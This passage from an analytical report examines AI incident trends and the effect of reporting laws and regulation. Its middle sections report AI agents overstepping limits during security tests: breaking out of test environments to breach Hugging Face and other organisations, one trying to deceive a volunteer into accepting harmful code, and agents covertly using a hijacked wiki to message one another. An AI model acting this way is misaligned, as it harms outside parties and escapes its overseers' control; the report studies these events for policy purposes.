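The deepfake study is harder to interpret because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for media attention through Google searches, uses the GitHub popularity of eight open-source programs in place of exposure. The researchers halved the weight of each star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, every 24 months to allow for old software falling out of use. In full, the model is:

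**log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × media attention + log(exposure)**

The researchers subtracted the expected value from the actual one, both on a log scale. The upward shift of March 2022 appears in this difference, which from then until September 2025 averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the series mean.

That is a modest increase, and its size depends on which earlier period you compare it with. The adjusted level was close to average from 2017 to mid-2020, then well below average (−0.83) until early 2022. Much of the jump in March 2022 was therefore a recovery from an unusually low period.

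The shift is also hard to interpret as a change in harm per use, because the model already includes a curve for growth over time. The shift therefore measures how far incidents departed from that curve, not how much harm each deepfake did. The curve bends upwards, which suggests that incidents were growing faster than the popularity of the tools, but that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

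GitHub stars also miss whole types of deepfake. The programs the researchers name swap faces, so their popularity is weak evidence about cloned voices or videos that a commercial service generates from a written description. The researchers link the March 2022 shift to the release of two of these programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

They varied several settings, including how quickly old stars lose weight, and the shift remained. However, a more detailed version of the analysis, which splits the period after 2022 in two, finds that the adjusted level fell back almost to average (+0.05) between February and September 2025. The AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, more than ever before, but the programs' popularity had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or stars had simply risen faster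 than incidents.

### Why deliberate misuse is harder to measure

A robotaxi company knows how many miles its cars drove without a crash, but scammers don't report their failed calls, and most people who hang up on a scammer don't report the call either. Without a count of failed attempts, researchers can't calculate how often scams succeed.

Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they studied AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. They used reports from Verizon, a US telecoms company that collects data on security breaches. From the year ending in October 2024 to the year ending in October 2025, recorded breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The researchers attributed the fall to noise, partly because Verizon's sources change each year and the size of most of the firms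 was unknown. They had no figure for the number of attacks, so they called the trend unclassifiable.

AI companies can see some attempts at misuse. Anthropic, for instance, gave Verizon data on 793 users or groups it had confirmed were breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. But a company can't see what people do with its competitors' models, or with open models they run on their own computers.

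The data on investment scams that use deepfakes are only slightly better. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI published no comparable figure for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues also cite surveys, now at least nine years old, which found that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation.

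The same rise in scam victims can be classed as escalating or mitigating, depending on how exposure is measured. Suppose the number of victims rose by half, as the FBI complaints did. If exposure is the number of US adults scammers can reach online, it has stayed level, because about 96% of adults use the internet and that share has barely changed since 2023. Harm per person therefore rose by half, and the trend is escalating. If exposure is the number of attempted scams, and attempts quadrupled, then harm per attempt fell by more than 60% and the trend is mitigating.

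Mengesha and colleagues think the number of attempts probably grew faster than the number of victims. This might mean that people are learning to recognise these scams, or that attempts have become cheaper. A gang that pays people to make phone calls may need one victim in every 1,000 calls to make a profit. If software makes the calls for almost nothing, one in 10,000 may be enough. At that rate, harm per call would be 90% lower, but a gang that made 20 times as many calls would have twice as many victims.

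## What would push incidents up or hold them down if governments did not act?

AI use is still growing, and companies are handing more work to AI agents that nobody closely supervises. If governments left the present rules roughly as they are, both trends would push incidents up. Company fixes, lawsuits, insurers and more experienced users would push them down. These restraints work best when a company loses money or customers because of the harm it causes. They do much less to stop a scammer, or anyone else who runs a copied model on their own computer.

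### More users and less supervision

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025 and more than 1.2 billion a year later, an increase of about 40%, compared with roughly 150% a year over the previous two years. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025. It got there about seven months late. Growth then picked up again, and *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) reports a gain of 200 million users in two months. But another sixfold rise like that of 2024 and 2025 would take ChatGPT to about 7 billion users, most of the world's population, so it can't keep growing at the old rate for long.

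The amount of work each user gives to AI has more room to grow. ChatGPT had about 59 million paying users in February 2026 and more than 100 million by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Businesses are also using AI more intensively. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June and compared the answers with those from a year earlier:

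| Respondents whose organisation... | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| regularly uses AI in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| uses AI in three or more functions | 51% | 56% |
| is scaling up agents (revenue of $1 billion or more) | 27% | 40% |
| is scaling up agents (smaller organisations) | 22% | 22% |

Nearly every organisation in the survey already uses AI somewhere, so the share using it has almost stopped rising. Large companies' use of agents is growing much faster. One respondent in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, but 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year.

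Agents can raise harm per use by removing the person who would have caught a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts coding assistants, whose users review the output before it takes effect, with customer service chatbots that act on their own. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer service chatbot.

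Agents are also taking on longer jobs. Trout and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of the tasks agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error 82% of the time, but a 200-step job only 13% of the time. To do as well on the longer job, it would have to make 90% fewer errors per step. Real agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so the drop is less steep, but a longer job still leaves more time for something to go wrong before a person checks.

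### New capabilities and cheaper misuse

Some harms can't happen until a model is good enough to cause them. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested a new Anthropic model on simulated multi-step cyberattacks and found a significant improvement over earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Trout and colleagues report that models of this class, with safeguards off, have found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their software. The same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so it is unclear whether it will raise or lower the number of successful attacks.

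Misuse is also getting cheaper. Tinkoff and colleagues note that the price of each unit of text that AI models process has fallen. Lower costs let scammers profit from a lower success rate and make it worthwhile to target people and small businesses with less to steal.

Safeguards help less against people trying to get around them. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes tests in which several leading models were rated "good" or "very good" for safety in normal use, but every model did worse on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Criminals can also avoid a company's safeguards by downloading an open-weight model, which they can run and modify themselves. The co-chairs of Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, consider these models more competitive than ever.

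### The agent incidents of mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI also disclosed that agents had acted against outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three intrusions by its models to six test runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor left them connected.

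AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's six runs came from a review of 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, while AISI's rate was 8%. Neither rate shows how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI's task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies three conditions that all the cases shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route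 to the internet.

Older incident data could not have predicted these events. Even if a forecaster had put them in an existing category such as system safety failures, that category's growth rate was based on other kinds of failure in products the public used. The chance of these events depended on the number of test runs inside companies and government institutes, and the victims had not chosen to use the models.

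It is less clear whether the cases mark the start of a trend. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two company disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, though they show that the risk is real. IST asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. OpenAI's account supports that idea, since earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the apparent cluster is partly a result of that search. Incident counts may also understate the cluster, because OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three affected organisations in a single entry.

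### Many products, few models

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments of this kind of AI, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model, such as one introduced by a software update, can therefore appear in thousands of products at once, whereas human employees don't all acquire the same weakness at the same time.

Shared faults make incidents harder to forecast from past totals. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 a year, and usually between 80 and 120. If all 10,000 companies rely on one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere, the long-run average is still 100 a year. But in most years none would fail, and about once a century all of them would, so we could learn very little about the risk from a few quiet years.

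Concentration also makes fixes spread faster. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the new one gave safer answers about self-harm to everyone who used it. But a developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Is capability outpacing reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that AI agents' capability is improving faster than their reliability. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults.

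The reliability score averages three qualities: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes, and whether its stated confidence matches its performance. The score rose only slightly over two years of new models, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and barely any on the general ones.

Part of this lag may come from how the researchers measured consistency. For each task, they calculated:

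**consistency of outcome = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²**

An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If the failing agent improves to four successes in five attempts, its score on that task drops to 0.36. A more capable agent can therefore look less reliable because it can now do a task some of the time. This still matters for incidents because a company would never deploy an agent that always fails but might well deploy one that usually works.

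The researchers scored rule-breaking separately. On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, far less often than older models did. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Another language model judged the results, which adds some uncertainty, but the study indicates that agents now break rules much less often, though they have become only slightly more consistent.

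Anthropic's tests also suggest that newer models behave better. In its three incidents, the oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases that differed in many ways. It later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at "concerning rates".

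A more capable model can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often. The chance of harm depends on how often a model tries something harmful and how often it succeeds. Suppose an old model tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, while a new one tries in only 2% of runs but succeeds in half of those attempts. The new model misbehaves 80% less often but causes harm ten times as often (1% of runs instead of 0.1%). Tests that count only attempts would not detect this increase in harm.

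### Why severity can rise while frequency falls

As AI systems become more reliable, people trust them with more important work. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50, and the agent wrongly pays out the maximum once in every 100 cases. The average loss is 50 cents per case. A better agent makes this mistake only once in 500 cases, so the shop raises the limit to $1,000. Errors have fallen by 80%, but the average loss has quadrupled to $2 per case.

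Trout and colleagues warn that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and two cases fit that warning. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline one passenger's discount. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, which the company blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Prominent cases like these show that the largest losses have grown, and a single large loss can outweigh thousands of small ones, but a few cases can't establish a trend in average severity.

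Incidents can also become more frequent but less severe on average, for example if robotaxi companies drive more miles and report more bumps at walking speed. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues report how often agents break rules separately from how severe the violations are. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging a rare disaster with many harmless results could hide it.

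### Who has a reason to fix the problem?

Restraints other than government depend on who suffers the harm and whether that person can make the responsible company pay. The last column in this table is a rough judgement:

| Type of harm | Who suffers | Pressure to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Strong, because customers can leave |
| A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | An outsider | Strong, because the victim knows whom to sue |
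| An agent under test enters another company's systems | An outsider | Moderate, if somebody notices |
| An algorithm unfairly rejects a job applicant | An outsider | Weak, because the applicant rarely finds out |
| A scammer clones a voice with downloaded software | An outsider | Very weak, because the scammer profits from the harm |

Customers can give developers a strong reason to make their products more dependable. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors. But the people who appear in sexual deepfakes are not customers of the company whose software made the images, and some of its customers may be paying for the ability to make them.

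Public failures can lead to quick fixes when a company controls its product centrally. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and a month later it described further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI is introducing real-time monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. But these fixes came only after someone had noticed the problem, and the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves.

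AI developers are also telling outsiders less about their models. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a disclosure index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

It is hard to tell how much companies would do without government pressure. According to Stanford HAI, the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, but this may not have been purely voluntary, since only 12% of organisations said that no regulation had influenced them. Companies were also under official scrutiny when they made fixes after the agent incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU could open formal investigations as early as December.

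### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can make companies pay for harm to others under general liability law, even if governments pass no new AI rules. US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024, according to Trout and colleagues. Lawsuits take years, and the threat of one deters companies most when the victim can identify a wealthy defendant and show that its product caused the harm. That is plausible for a death after long conversations with a chatbot, but much harder for a small loss spread over many people or a scam run from another country.

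Insurers can act sooner by charging careful companies less. Trout and colleagues point to anaesthesia in the United States, where malpractice insurers and doctors pooled data on past claims to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in that period, so insurance can't explain the whole decline.

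AI insurance is not yet ready to play that role. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

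Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. An exclusion can make a company more cautious, because it then has to cover its own losses. This works less well for a start-up that would go bankrupt after a large claim, leaving its victims without compensation. Trout and colleagues also accept that insurers can do little about criminal misuse and that private markets can't cover most losses above about $50 billion.

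### User learning and slower growth

People get better at using AI safely as they learn where it fails, and Trout and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in incidents relative to use. Experience also helps people who are exposed to AI without using it themselves. In AISI's most serious case, a cautious human reviewer stopped the harmful code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment.

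Learning has to keep up with new users and new techniques to hold incidents down. At least 29% of ChatGPT's current weekly users were not using it weekly at the end of 2025. Advice can also go out of date. Knowing to look for strange-looking hands in fake videos stops helping once video generators draw hands correctly.

If adoption levelled off, incidents would grow more slowly, but that alone wouldn't make them fall. The number of people is a poor guide to how many agents there could be, since one person can run hundreds of them and an agent can start others. For now, cost may limit the number of agents more than the number of potential users does.

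### Will growth or correction win?

The answer depends on whether harm per use falls fast enough to offset the growth in use. The required fall is easy to calculate:

**required fall in harm per use = 1 − 1 ÷ growth factor of use**

If AI use grows by 40% a year, as ChatGPT's user numbers did over the past year, harm per use has to fall by 29% a year to keep total harm from rising. If use triples, harm per use has to fall by 67%. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the use of agents grew that fast, harm per use would have to fall by more than 75%.

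Harm per use fell in 2025 by about 44% for US chatbots and 43% for self-driving cars, enough in each case to offset growth in use of roughly 75%. Use of both tripled, so these falls weren't enough, but they would be if growth slowed to ChatGPT's recent rate and the improvement continued. This is the strongest reason to expect ordinary correction to work. Trout and colleagues add that developers can learn from experience in a cycle of about eight months with AI agents, compared with ten years for cars.

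That improvement may not continue. Most of the gain for chatbots came from one company's model updates, and Waymo's injury rate has improved little recently. Competition could also keep safeguards from keeping up with growth. In comments published by the University of Surrey, an academic welcomed Anthropic's call for developers to coordinate their pace but noted that it would be difficult for one company to slow down alone. In 2025, IST ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

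Their strongest argument is that companies and users usually start preventing a harm after it has appeared. Suppose each new kind of harm causes 100 incidents in its first year, 50 in its second, 25 in its third and so on, as people learn to prevent it. If one new kind appears each year, the total settles at just under 200 incidents a year. If the number of new kinds doubles every year, the total doubles too, even though each kind causes fewer incidents every year.

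Nobody has measured how quickly new kinds of AI harm are appearing. The agent incidents show that a new kind can appear within months, but they also involved test conditions that developers can change. Fixes by companies have a good chance of reducing harm from chatbots and robotaxis, where a known company controls the product and growth in use may slow. Fixes are much less likely to reduce harm from scams and deepfakes, because the people who cause it don't want to prevent it and can keep using old versions of the software after the developer has fixed it.

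## What does governance do to the harm, and to the count?

A law can change how often AI harms people, how often someone records the harm, or both. Keeping unsafe robotaxis off the road reduces harm, for example, while requiring robotaxi companies to report every crash mostly raises the count. Some laws do both, so recorded incidents can rise even when a law reduces harm.

Take an invented country with 10,000 AI harms a year, 5% of which reach a database. It passes a law that halves the harm and obliges companies to report, which raises the reporting probability to 20%:

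| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 10,000 | 5,000 | × 0.5 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 20% | × 4 |
| Recorded incidents | 500 | 1,000 | × 2 |

Recorded incidents double even though harm has halved, because reporting is four times as likely. Harm would have to fall by 75% to keep the count level. If the reporting probability stays at 20%, later changes in the count will again reflect changes in harm, but a trend line that spans the law's start date is misleading.

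The two kinds of rule overlap because a report can lead to a fix. Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and note that reports under the EU's AI Act trigger individual investigations. A reporting duty may therefore reduce harm eventually, but it affects the count sooner, because companies have to file reports before anyone can learn from them.

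### The reporting duties in December 2026

The main duties in the EU and the US are these:

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably not in practice until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
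| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | From 2027 |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports.

Article 73 looks the most likely to produce large numbers of reports, because it covers high-risk systems, which include software for tasks such as screening job applicants. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

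The EU amended the Act days before that date, on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, with a separate date for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 lies outside those sections, so the reporting duty may formally have started on time. But it covers only incidents involving high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. Providers therefore probably have little or nothing to report under it before the end of 2027.

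Article 55 is already in use. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

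The wiki case is an example of what the public learns from this process. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

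In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or that damage exceeds $1 billion;
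- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The last category doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the legal text published by CounselStack. Members of the public can also file reports, and the state keeps them confidential. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals each year, as McGuireWoods (2025) notes. A developer that fails to comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

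New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which uses the same definition. China also had a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, although Mengesha and colleagues leave it out of their list.

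### Why these laws may add little to public databases

Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty under these state laws to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The condition that the test not be designed to provoke such behavior was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the actual damage was small.

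*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) notes that the governor vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, considers the veto a mistake.

The EU's law reaches further. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable there, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. But similar cases may not have to be reported in future, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model breaks out of a closed test and attacks a real system. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

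The public databases drew their records of the breach from the news. The AIID has one record of it, and AIM has at least three. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later. On 23 August, AIM added OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). An official investigation had put the breach back in the news, so the count rose without any new harm.

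Most AIID incidents don't involve the companies these laws cover. About half of the database's recent additions involve fabricated media, and scammers won't report their own scams. Of the incidents added between May and July 2026, 13 (about 9%) fall under policing, automated decisions, employment and profiling, the closest matches to the EU's stand-alone high-risk uses. Article 73 would have covered at most these 13, and only those that happened in the EU and met the threshold for a serious incident.

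Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty can even give companies a reason to assess risks carelessly or not at all, if it covers only what their own assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

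Companies will send some Article 73 reports to national authorities and others to the AI Office, which now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the reports or share them with the public. California's anonymised yearly totals won't help the AIID much either, because they don't describe specific events.

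Even regulators lack a count of AI incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. For now, a big increase in public records is more likely to come from press coverage of such inquiries than from incident reports.

### What happened when reporting became compulsory elsewhere

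Data breaches show how much a broad duty to report can change a count. From 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required most organisations to tell a regulator about serious breaches of personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 3,300 breach reports in the year to March 2018 and about 13,800 the following year, according to its annual report. The number of breaches is very unlikely to have quadrupled in a year, so most of the rise must have come from organisations that had previously kept quiet, and from some that reported trivial cases to be safe.

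California's compulsory collision reports for self-driving cars offer a closer comparison to AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed 793 of these reports from that one state, more than ten times the 75 self-driving incidents that the AIID recorded worldwide between July 2014 and February 2025.

The register includes minor bumps, so that ratio doesn't estimate how many incidents the AIID misses, but it gives a rough idea of how the trend would change if a database switched from news reports to compulsory ones. If the AIID had started adding every California collision in 2023, its count of self-driving incidents would have jumped that year even with no additional crashes, and a forecaster who extended that trend to 2030 would have predicted a steep rise in incidents.

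Both examples are broader than the AI laws. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, and California's crash rule has no minimum level of damage. SB 53 covers a handful of developers and mostly requires reports only after a death or injury. An AI law would probably need a much lower reporting threshold to have a similar effect on the count, and the databases would need access to the reports.

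### Self-driving cars after Uber and Cruise

The California register also contains the clearest evidence that an intervention reduced AI harm. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and within days Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide. Its collisions in California, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. The algorithm that Abraham and colleagues used to find breaks in the data detected one within three months of the suspension.

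By contrast, self-driving incidents recorded in the AIID rose slightly after the suspension, by 0.37 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to a spike in media coverage. Someone who judged the suspension by the AIID would have concluded that it made things worse.

The suspension almost certainly caused the drop in Cruise's collisions, because it took the cars off the road. The number of collisions per mile may not have changed. Some passengers presumably took cars with human drivers instead, so total road injuries may have fallen by less than Cruise's figures suggest.

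The case of Uber is similar but harder to measure. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber voluntarily suspended all its self-driving operations almost immediately, federal investigators opened an inquiry, and several states tightened their rules for testing. The AIID's count of self-driving incidents was 0.68 standard deviations lower in the six months after the death than in the six months before. But the suspension came so soon after the death that both events have the same "before" and "after" months, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the crash, the suspension and the new state rules.

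Abraham and colleagues tested 17 events in this way, eight of them regulatory. After they corrected for the number of tests, none had a statistically significant effect. They had expected eight of the 17 to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after three of those, rose after four and stayed about the same after one. Two versions of the same federal policy on automated vehicles, published a year apart, seemed to have opposite effects, with incidents falling by 1.17 standard deviations after one and rising by 1.97 after the other.

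These results don't show that regulation fails, because the test had little chance of detecting a success. The AIID recorded an average of 0.62 self-driving incidents a month, or fewer than four in six months. With the usual month-to-month variation, a drop from that average to zero for half a year gives a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 1.8. Statistical significance requires about 2.2, before any correction for multiple tests, so the test would usually have missed the effect of a rule that ended all recorded incidents.

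### Did TikTok's rule reduce deepfake incidents?

Abraham and colleagues compared deepfake incidents in the three months before and after each of 22 governance events. They used the adjusted series described earlier, which subtracts the incidents predicted from media attention, the popularity of deepfake software and a trend over time. The table shows six of the results. The p-values allow for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

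| Event | Date | Change (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on deepfakes (SB 751) | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California law on deepfakes (AB 730) | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
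| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

The researchers conclude that early rules on a platform reduced the risk, but later, broad frameworks did not. They attribute the difference to who controls the technology. TikTok can remove a video from its service, but no regulator can recall free software that anonymous users around the world have copied thousands of times.

The data barely support this explanation, though it is sensible. The AIID recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month after the summer of 2020, so the three months after TikTok's update would typically contain about one. In a month with no incidents, the adjusted series can move only because the predicted number moves. The recorded rate was slightly higher after June 2020 than before (0.3 a month compared with 0.2). The adjusted series fell because the model predicted a larger increase than the AIID recorded,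 so the fall does not show that fewer deepfakes hurt people.

The low period in the adjusted series began in July 2020, a month before TikTok acted, so TikTok's policy can't have caused the fall unless word of it had already changed what people did. A more detailed version of the analysis labels the period "COVID-era suppression". TikTok is also just one platform, whereas the AIID's deepfakes came from all over the internet.

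Facebook's contest to build better detection software is another reason for doubt. The adjusted series rose after the contest by almost exactly as much as it later fell after TikTok's update. The researchers suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes. If so, the series partly measures detection. The reasoning that attributes the fall to TikTok's update would also imply that Facebook's contest caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that a series based on so few incidents swings widely by chance. The significance test doesn't fully allow for this, because it treats neighbouring months as independent.

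The results for the broad frameworks are just as hard to interpret. The Bletchley Declaration is a statement by governments and binds nobody. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to apply later, so it required little of anyone in the following three months. A null result at those dates doesn't show how a binding rule would perform once a regulator enforced it.

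Abraham and colleagues also grouped the events into four waves and compared the six months before and after each:

| Wave | Date | Change (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Standards and the proposal for the EU AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| Global AI governance | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
| Labels for AI content on platforms | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |

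Both significant results are increases, which the researchers think reflect a rise that was already under way. This is the basic weakness of before-and-after comparisons. If incidents are already rising, a law with no effect will look harmful, and the benefit of one that works may not show. The last wave also weakens the case for platform rules, because the labels, a platform measure, had no detectable effect.

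The paper's main text states that TikTok's policy reduced risk, but its appendix describes the results only as associations in time, because governments and companies don't choose the dates of their interventions at random and other events may fall in the same months. The appendix's description is correct, so the TikTok result is poor evidence of a large benefit, though it is compatible with one.

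Taken with the Cruise case, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a regulator can stop harm quickly when one company runs the system and needs a permit. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators look for similar points of control, such as cloud computing providers, companies that sell access to models, and platforms that host them. Nobody has yet measured how well this works.

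### The missing control group

A better test would compare places with and without a rule over the same period:

**effect of the rule = change where it applies − change where it does not**

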